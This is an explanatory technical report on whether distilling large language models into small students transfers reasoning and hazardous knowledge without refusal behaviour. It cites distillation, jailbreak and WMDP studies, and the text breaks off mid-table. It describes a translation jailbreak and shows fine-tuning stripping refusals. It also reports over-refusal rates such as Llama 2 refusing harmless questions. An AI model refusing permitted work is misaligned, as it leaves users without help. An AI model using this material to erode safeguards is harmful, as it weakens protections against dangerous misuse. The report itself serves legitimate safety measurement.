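# Whether Distilling Frontier AI into Small Models Transfers Capability Without Safety Behavior

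## What distillation is and how its effects on safety are measured

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and expensive to run and the student is small, so a developer gets much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the running cost. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. On images of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on its own and 74 when it also learned to match the large one's outputs.

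Language models complicated distillation because developers train them both to be useful and to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and a student may learn one behavior without the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on unauthorized distillation states that someone who copies a model's core capabilities does not necessarily copy its safety measures. The Forum, an association of large AI developers, offers no measurements in the brief, and obtaining them requires care in choosing what to compare.

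A student model has usually been trained before distillation begins. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model can continue a document but has not been trained as an assistant, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Further training on requests and good responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, and that stage usually includes some safety training. Either kind can become a student. The student's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) just before distillation are called the starting checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint matters when measuring lost safety behavior because a base model has no trained refusals that distillation could remove.

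### Three forms of distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The original form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the single right answer. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the student learns something from that ratio about how the teacher generalizes. In one test they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and its simplest form requires both models to use the same vocabulary.

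The second form needs only the teacher's written responses. The developer collects them and fine-tunes the student on them, which means training it further on this smaller, chosen dataset. Song and Zheng, in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), call this sequence-level distillation. Anyone who can query a model can distill it this way, with or without permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its small R1 models by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from the full-size R1, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

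In both approaches, the student trains on text it did not write, so its training does not cover what to do after it makes a mistake the teacher would never make. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score every token of it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training on others' text to watching a chess grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. Developers also combine methods. The small model Qwen3-8B, for example, learned its reasoning first from text its teacher had written and then from the teacher's scores on its own text.

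In all three cases, the person running the distillation picks the prompts. If none of the prompts is harmful, even a very safe teacher has no reason to refuse, so the training data will contain few or no refusals.

### The loss function

Training works by lowering a number, the loss, that measures how far the student is from the target. The standard loss for matching probabilities has two parts:

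L = (1 − a) × CE + a × KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the token that actually comes next in the training text, so it is small when the student expected that token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the two models' whole distributions. It is the sum, over every possible next token, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between CE and KL. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues use 0.5 in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher. They also divided both models' raw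 scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distributions and makes the small ratios count for more.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens. The prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question, and the reference answer begins with "Use".

| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| You | 0.2 | 0.2 |
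| Sorry | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The cross-entropy is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or 0.236 + 0 − 0.110 = 0.126. With a = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.126, or about 0.41.

With a = 0.5, the loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's distribution and complete certainty about the reference token, at 0.85 for "Use", 0.10 for "You" and 0.05 for "Sorry". So training lowers the chance of an apology from 30% to 5%, below the teacher's 10%. That is an improvement for this question, but only experiments can show whether training also reduces refusals on questions that deserve them.

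Setting a to 0 leaves ordinary fine-tuning, which is the second form of distillation if the teacher wrote the text. Thinking Machines point out that this has the same objective on average, because text sampled from the teacher reflects its probabilities, although each sample gives only one token at each position instead of the probabilities of all possible tokens.

On-policy distillation commonly reverses the divergence to KL(student ‖ teacher), called reverse KL. If the student in the example writes "Sorry", the penalty is ln(0.3/0.1), about 1.10. If it writes "Use", the penalty is ln(0.5/0.7), about −0.34, which is in effect a small reward. The average penalty, weighted by the student's probability of writing each token, is the reverse KL, here about 0.16. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general result. The direction matters when a small student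 cannot match its teacher perfectly. Forward KL, which the standard loss uses, penalizes the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

### Capability and refusal

A model can contain the information needed to answer a dangerous question and still decline to give it. It can also agree cheerfully and produce nonsense. Souly, Lu and colleagues built a test around this distinction in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). They had tried to reproduce a published result in which translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic supposedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The model did respond, but mostly with vague or incoherent text and nothing an attacker could use. Their scoring rule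 therefore multiplies two things:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. A refusal and a willing answer with no content both score zero.

A small student model might get a low harm score only because it lacks the ability to give harmful answers. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crimes, checks for this in Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of the time, depending on the attack. When an attack succeeded, the model could produce structured, multi-step instructions comparable to those of larger models, so its low scores came mainly from refusal. This result covers only one small model, and a weaker one could easily score low because of inability instead.

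Developers who want to measure capability alone often use a "helpful-only" version of a model, one that rarely or never refuses. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that ordinary assistants often decline the questions needed to test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested helpful-only and fully trained versions of Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run a campaign autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, outside testers likewise had both a launch candidate of OpenAI's model and a "railfree" version of it.

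### Rates, and the judges behind them

The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. Many studies ask the harmful questions directly, without trying to trick the model. Some papers instead report a safety rate, the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely. If every response counts as either safe or unsafe, the two rates add up to 100%. A safety rate can combine refusals with harmless answers. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, separates the two and found that most of GPT-5's harmless outputs were refusals.

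A model that refused every prompt would have a perfect safety rate but be useless, so researchers use a third measure, the over-refusal rate. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines it as the share of safe prompts that a model fully or partly refuses. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, provides a widely used set of 250 harmless questions with alarming vocabulary ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Researchers should also measure over-refusal in any student model that becomes less safe, because some of the refusals it lost may have been of harmless prompts.

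People rarely read all the responses. An automated judge does the labelling, and the simplest judge just searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Measured against human raters on a scale from 0 to 1, Souly and colleagues found that this method overstated harm by 0.48 on average. Later judges are themselves language models. Some are classifiers trained for the job, and others are general models working from a written rubric. Mu, in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), ran six of them on the same human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with people 92.3% of the time; StrongREJECT managed 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On a harder set with the plain refusals taken out, more than a third of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as harmful were not. (The two datasets came from the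 teams behind JADES and JailMeter, another of the six, which may flatter those two a little.)

A judge model can also score refusal and harm separately. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses one judge model to label whether a response declines and whether it contains usable harmful content. The judge's agreement with a human annotator on harmful content reached a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between judges was lower in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), where three judges had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66 on individual responses, though averages over many responses showed broadly the same trends.

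Errors like these would be tolerable if they affected every model equally, but uneven errors can make equally safe models look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge correctly flags 76% of the harmful answers from one system and 90% from the other, but it also wrongly flags 16% and 30% of their safe answers, so the measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%. This could plausibly happen in distillation studies, because a distilled student often writes in a different style and at a different length from the model it started as. The number of attempts also matters, because a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

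### Three comparisons

In a hypothetical test, four models receive the same harmful requests, and the same judge scores their responses. The attack success rates are 40% for the teacher, 10% for the starting checkpoint, 38% for the distilled student, and 35% for a control. The control is a copy of the starting checkpoint fine-tuned on a similar amount of harmless text that the teacher did not write.

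Comparing the student with the teacher shows what carried over. The student is 2 points safer, so a paper with only these two models could truthfully report that distillation preserved the teacher's safety, even though the teacher was not very safe. Compared with its starting checkpoint, the student lost 28 points. Comparing it with the control shows that distillation itself caused 3 of those points, a difference that could be chance on a few hundred requests. The other 25 came from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken refusal even when the text is harmless.

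None of these gaps shows whether the training text contained refusals. To find out, researchers have to read the data, or distill again with refusals added and check whether the rate falls.

Published studies often have only part of this. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less safe than the original model in every safety test. That is a loss against the starting checkpoint, and by itself it cannot separate the effect of R1's outputs from the effect of any further training. Budathoki and colleagues come closer to a full set. They distilled instruction-tuned models on harmless instructions in the models' usual chat format, and trained controls on the same instructions and reference answers without the teacher's probabilities. Two of their results, as attack success rates:

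| Model | Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | Llama 3B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher as released | 12.05% | 8.69% |
| Starting checkpoint | 16.04% | 12.18% |
| Fine-tuned control | 53.18% | 22.50% |
| Distilled student | 51.36% | 39.75% |

Both students became much less safe. The Gemma control lost slightly more safety than the Gemma student, so the teacher's probabilities cannot explain the student's decline. The Llama student was 17 points worse than its control, which points to distillation, but the size of that gap depends heavily on the loss function. With reverse KL, or with both divergences combined, the Llama student scored about 26.5%, only 4 points worse than the control.

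The teacher row is the least reliable because the paper's set-up lists the released models as teachers, while one of its results tables labels them fine-tuned. Fine-tuning in chat format raised the Gemma teacher's own rate to 46.36%. Distillation therefore appears to have failed to pass on safety if the Gemma student is compared with the released teacher, but the student looks like a fairly faithful copy if it is compared with the fine-tuned one.

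## How much reasoning ability a small student gains

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 together with six much smaller students. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters (weights), compared with R1's 671 billion, but it scored 28.9% on a hard mathematics exam where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how it made the students. Outside researchers have since compared each student with its starting checkpoint on at least one test.

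### DeepSeek's recipe

R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek ran two rounds of this and collected the distillation data between them. It gave the partly trained R1 a large set of problems, sampled several solutions to each, and kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules checked some of the answers, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, checked others against a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. That left about 600,000 samples.

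Another 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many of these came from the data DeepSeek had already used to fine-tune V3, and for some tasks V3 wrote out reasoning before the answer. So the common description of the data as 800,000 samples from R1, which DeepSeek also uses, is slightly inaccurate. The reasoning samples came from a version of R1 that had not yet gone through the second round of reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

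| Domain | Samples | Average tokens per sample | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

Mathematics and code make up about 92% of the text. General samples are 22% of the total by count, but they are short.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned each student for two or three passes over the whole set. It did no reinforcement learning on the students afterwards because it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself, though it expected reinforcement learning to raise their scores substantially.

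| Student | Starting checkpoint | Type |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned |

DeepSeek calls all six starting checkpoints "base models", using the term loosely for whatever model a student started from. Of the six, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama has "Instruct" in its name, the label that Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Meta, which makes Llama, give their instruction-tuned models. The other five students started from true base models, so they had no trained refusals to lose.

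### Scores before and after

Four tests recur in this literature. AIME is an American high-school mathematics exam with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The scores below are percentages correct on a single try, averaged over repeated runs. DeepSeek measured the scores for R1 and the students. The starting scores for the two Qwen models come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), and those for Llama come from *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a technical report by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

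| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (start) | 11.3 | 51.7 | – | – |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 | 64.3 | – | – |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
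| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (start) | 25.8 | 73.8 | 50.5 | – |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

On AIME, the 1.5B student closed about 26% of the gap between its starting checkpoint and R1, the 7B student 59%, and the Llama 70B student 82%. On MATH-500, they closed 71%, 86% and 88%. A very small student therefore picks up most of R1's skill on ordinary competition problems, but much less on the hardest ones.

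Small differences in this table mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that single runs of the 32B student on AIME 2024 scored anywhere from 60% to 80%. Averaging over many runs, as DeepSeek did, removes much of that noise, but the exam has only 30 problems, so I wouldn't rank the three largest students on it. The gains over the starting checkpoints are far too big for noise to explain.

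Memorized answers don't explain the gains either, because the students also improved on the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had released them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that the 1.5B student scored 22.3% on that exam, against 5.7% for its starting checkpoint, and the 7B student scored 39.0%, against 8.7%. In NVIDIA's tests, the Llama student scored 55.0%, against 6.7% for its starting checkpoint.

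Part of the gain comes from a higher limit on answer length, which was 32,768 tokens for the students and only 4,096 for the original Qwen mathematics models. But more text is not enough unless the model uses it better. When DeepSeek let GPT-4o attempt each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts are less useful than a single reasoning trace because they cannot build on one another, while a model can correct its earlier mistakes within a trace.

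*Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) has cleaner before-and-after figures for coding and science. Its models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 further trained on 105,000 samples.

| Size | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6.7 → 16.7 | 32.8 → 34.3 | 11.3 → 18.0 |
| 7B | 10.0 → 43.3 | 33.3 → 42.9 | 30.7 → 46.4 |
| 14B | 16.7 → 46.7 | 43.4 → 51.5 | 37.4 → 54.4 |
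| 32B | 16.7 → 70.0 | 45.5 → 62.1 | 47.3 → 66.0 |

Every score rose, but the score on GPQA, the science test, rose least at each model size. The 3B model gained 1.5 points on it, or about three questions. GPQA questions require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, and a small model may lack that knowledge.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

A small model could in principle learn to reason through reinforcement learning, as R1 did, without a teacher. DeepSeek tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, the same starting checkpoint as its 32B student, training it on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, or over five million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled student scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%. Their MATH-500 scores were close, at 91.6% for the model trained without a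 teacher and 94.3% for the student.

So at this size, copying R1 worked better than rediscovering its methods, and DeepSeek argues that it also took far less compute. But that comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher. The two runs also used different training data, so the difference in their results may not come from the method alone.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to a controlled test by giving both methods the same questions. They got the opposite ranking, with reinforcement learning beating distillation in all but one of their models. Much of the disagreement is probably because their main teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, is far weaker than R1. A student gains a lot from distillation only if the teacher is much more capable than the student could become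 without it.

Javaheri and colleagues got better results by applying reinforcement learning after distillation than by using either method alone, on models of up to 3 billion parameters. This extra step can also make up for poorer training traces. DeepSeek left it out, so its students' scores are a low estimate of what a developer could get from the same data.

### Steadier answers or new problems solved

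A model's score can rise because it now usually solves problems it used to solve only, say, once in fifty tries, or because it now solves problems it never solved before. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) aims to distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

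1 − (1 − p)^k

Kim and colleagues define a model's accuracy as its chance of solving a problem in one try, averaged over all problems. They define its capability, more narrowly than usual, as its average chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries, and they generally set k to 256. A model can have higher accuracy than another but lower capability. In their example, one model solves three problems with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003 per try, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first has higher accuracy (0.60 against 0.50), but over 256 tries it solves 85% of the problems on average, while the second solves practically all of them.

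Their main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled 256 answers from it to each of 7,500 training problems and discarded the problems it never solved. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote solutions to the remaining problems, and they fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct solutions to each. This student could learn a better model's approach, but only on problems that its starting checkpoint could already solve sometimes. They compared it with DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which has the same starting checkpoint.

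Their own student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. Its lead over the starting checkpoint shrank as the number of tries per problem increased, and eventually the checkpoint overtook it. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of its starting checkpoint throughout. With 256 tries at each AIME 2025 problem, it solved 70.0% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for the checkpoint, which did no better with 512 tries.

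The difference is clearest on the hardest problems. The starting checkpoint had solved 18 of the MATH-500 problems between one and four times each in 256 attempts. Of those 18, Kim and colleagues' student never solved 7, while DeepSeek's student never solved 2.

Reinforcement learning produced results much like those of their own student. It raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share of problems solved within 256 tries stayed at about 97%. This is because the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so the model learns from the easier problems.

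Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone make it more reliable. The claim about reliability is better supported than the claim about new knowledge. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher than theirs, 800,000 samples instead of at most 30,000, and harder problems in its training data, and any of these could have helped it solve more. The gap on AIME 2025 is also only four problems out of 30. Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics, on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and they call for more rigorous ways to measure the transfer of knowledge.

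A more recent result fits the idea that much of the gain is in reliability. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to a 4-billion-parameter model that had already trained on its teacher's text. After distillation, the model's accuracy on one try, averaged over three mathematics tests, was still about 10 points below its starting checkpoint's accuracy with repeated tries.

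### Reasoning and factual recall

Factual recall changed in the opposite direction. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four of the R1 students on short factual questions, without access to documents. The questions came from TriviaQA, which has 17,944 fairly easy ones, and SimpleQA, which has 4,326 much harder ones that its makers selected by testing them against GPT-4.

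| Model | SimpleQA, start → student | TriviaQA, start → student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 28.5 | 79.0 |

Six of the eight scores fell, and the other two rose only slightly. The 32B student comes within 8 points of R1 on AIME 2024, yet it answers only about a quarter as many SimpleQA questions correctly. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found that models trained on R1's traces gave more false answers on three other tests of truthfulness.

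Some of the drop may come from the sample questions in the test prompt. Yao and colleagues gave the base models three sample questions with answers so that they would reply in the right format, and gave the students the same samples for fairness. DeepSeek had found that examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse, and they may affect R1's students the same way. The samples could therefore exaggerate the loss, but they are unlikely to hide a large gain.

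The most likely explanation for the contrast is the training data. Reasoning consists largely of procedures that apply to many problems, such as splitting a task into parts, checking a step, and going back after an error. A student sees these procedures repeatedly in 600,000 worked solutions. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical argument. In its simplified setting, a model fine-tuned on traces from a teacher that has learned to backtrack can search about as efficiently as the teacher, and avoids a search time that grows exponentially. Facts don't carry over between problems, since knowing who won one election doesn't help with the next, so a student has to see each fact in training. Only 6% of the text in DeepSeek's data was general material.

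Size matters too, because a model without documents to consult can recall only what its weights hold. Before distillation, the 70B Llama answered 21.9% of the SimpleQA questions, and the three smaller models answered between 5% and 10%. Reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it has stored. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, up from 20.1% for its base model. A small student that learns to reason still has fewer stored facts to retrieve.

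The lost answers may not all have disappeared from the weights. Yao and colleagues found that students often kept returning to the same mistaken idea or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning, and they argue that simple forgetting cannot explain these errors. None of these studies ran the obvious test of distilling the same student on equal amounts of reasoning and factual text and comparing the gains.

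Distillation also undid some of the Llama 70B student's training as an assistant. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that the student's score fell from 92.1% to 85.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format. Its score on Arena-Hard, which tests how well people would like its answers, fell from 72.9% to 65.4%.

### Small models in 2026

Newer students have surpassed the 2025 scores, partly because they have better teachers. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter reasoning model and uses its traces to train Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same checkpoints from which DeepSeek trained its two largest students. The new students consistently outperform DeepSeek's, even though they were trained on 100,000 samples, an eighth as many as DeepSeek used.

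Newer starting checkpoints have also helped. Qwen3-4B-Instruct comes from a family in which Alibaba distilled the smaller reasoning models from larger ones. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that it scores 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026. It outscores DeepSeek's 7B student on the 2024 and 2025 exams with little more than half the parameters.

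Somewhat larger open models have caught up with R1 itself. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares NVIDIA's model of that name with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B:

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.1 | 73.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.0 | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91.7 | 71.5 | 61.0 |

R1 scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 in NVIDIA's earlier tests and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's. The LiveCodeBench figures can't be compared directly with those in the R1 table because they cover a different set of problems. Developers now often combine distillation with reinforcement learning, so scores like these can't be attributed to distillation alone.

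The smallest models still struggle with advanced science after distillation. *Solving Without Stopping* distilled models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from a teacher that scored 49.9% on GPQA Diamond. Before distillation, the models had no fine-tuning, and all three scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they often hit the length limit before reaching an answer. All three improved with distillation, but only the 4-billion-parameter student scored above chance.

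## How much hazardous knowledge a student gains

Hazardous knowledge is information or skill that could materially help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Researchers have measured it in distilled models much less carefully than mathematical ability. Nobody appears to have published standard hazardous-knowledge scores comparing any of DeepSeek's R1 students with both its starting checkpoint and R1. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from an OpenAI experiment on cybersecurity, a study of ordinary chemistry, and experiments with teacher models whose knowledge researchers had deliberately suppressed.

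### Three sources of hazardous ability

A student can get hazardous ability from facts it learned in its own pretraining, from facts in the teacher's outputs, or from better reasoning about facts it already had. A developer's options depend on which source matters most. Deleting dangerous facts from the distillation data does little good if the student already learned them in pretraining, or if it mainly gained better reasoning, which it could have learned from algebra problems.

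Facts from pretraining seem to survive distillation fairly well. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept most of its general abilities after training on a small number of long reasoning traces from R1 or from QwQ, another reasoning model. The tests included MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. DeepSeek trained R1's students on far more text, and Yao and colleagues found that most of the students they tested became somewhat worse at recalling facts. R1's students probably learned few new facts about biology or chemistry, because their training text contained very little science.

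Researchers could tell the three sources apart by training four copies of the same starting checkpoint differently. One copy would train on the teacher's reasoning about unrelated problems, such as mathematics. Another would train on facts about the subject that the teacher had written down, without any worked reasoning. A third would train on both, and the fourth would be the fine-tuned control. Researchers would then test how well each copy recalls single facts and, separately, how well it combines facts supplied in the test. Harmless or invented facts would work as well as dangerous ones.

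Suppose a problem requires four facts, and a model solves it only if it recalls all four and then combines them correctly. With invented numbers, and treating each step as independent, the results might look like this:

| Training | Recalls each fact | Combines facts correctly | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 80% | 30% | 12% |
| Reasoning on unrelated problems | 80% | 70% | 29% |
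| Facts about the subject | 95% | 30% | 24% |
| Both | 95% | 70% | 57% |

For the starting checkpoint, the last column is 0.8⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.12. Reasoning practice more than doubles the model's success without teaching it any new facts, so the change would not show up on a recall test. The two kinds of training add 16 and 12 points separately, but 45 when combined.

The closest experiments to this one so far are in mathematics. Kim and colleagues compared two students distilled in different ways. DeepSeek's could solve a wider range of problems, which they attributed to new knowledge. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a distilled model solved problems its base model could not solve even with many tries, but attributes this to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

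Mathematics is a poor subject for settling this disagreement because a useful mathematical trick is both a fact to remember and a way of reasoning. The answer matters more for hazardous subjects, because if new reasoning patterns are enough, a student could learn to solve dangerous problems even if the developer had removed every dangerous fact from the training text.

### The WMDP test

The most common public test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 four-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *ICCU* (2026) describes a version with 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

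Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might use a language model. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. A public test of the most dangerous information would help attackers, so the team wrote questions about related material instead, such as background someone would need first or one component of a larger task. This is why the name includes the word "proxy". The team also removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

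Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. In the invented example above, WMDP would mostly measure the first column.

The usual scoring method makes this limitation worse for reasoning models. In the version that *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes, the researcher compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four options and counts the most probable one as its choice. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing would score about 25%. The model can't refuse because it doesn't write an answer, but it also doesn't write a reasoning trace, which is the main thing that distillation from R1 changes.

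Researchers could test both the starting checkpoint and the student in two ways, first by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers, and then by letting it reason before it answers. If the student improved on the checkpoint only in the second test, better reasoning would be the likely cause. In that test, researchers would need to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that writes its own response can refuse to answer.

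Multiple-choice scores are not interchangeable with scores on answers the model generates. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested models that researchers had used two methods to train to forget parts of the WMDP material. Both methods lowered multiple-choice scores somewhat, but when the model had to generate an answer, one method lowered the score and the other raised it.

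With 408 chemistry questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a small gain in a distillation study could be chance. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues checked whether a model ever succeeds in many tries. This method doesn't work on multiple-choice questions with four options, because a model that guesses at random will choose the right answer at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

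### Unmatched scores

Small models could do fairly well on WMDP before R1 existed. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports scores for 68 general models of 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters and 22 specialized ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model specialized for biomedicine scored 69.0% on the biology questions. DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter coding model scored 36.3% on cybersecurity. *ICCU* notes that the knowledge tested by WMDP overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining data. An R1 student could therefore get a high score without learning any of the answers from R1.

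Comparing a small model with an unrelated large one doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge a student gains either. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives cybersecurity scores for four open-weight models. It also tests them on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
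| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 |
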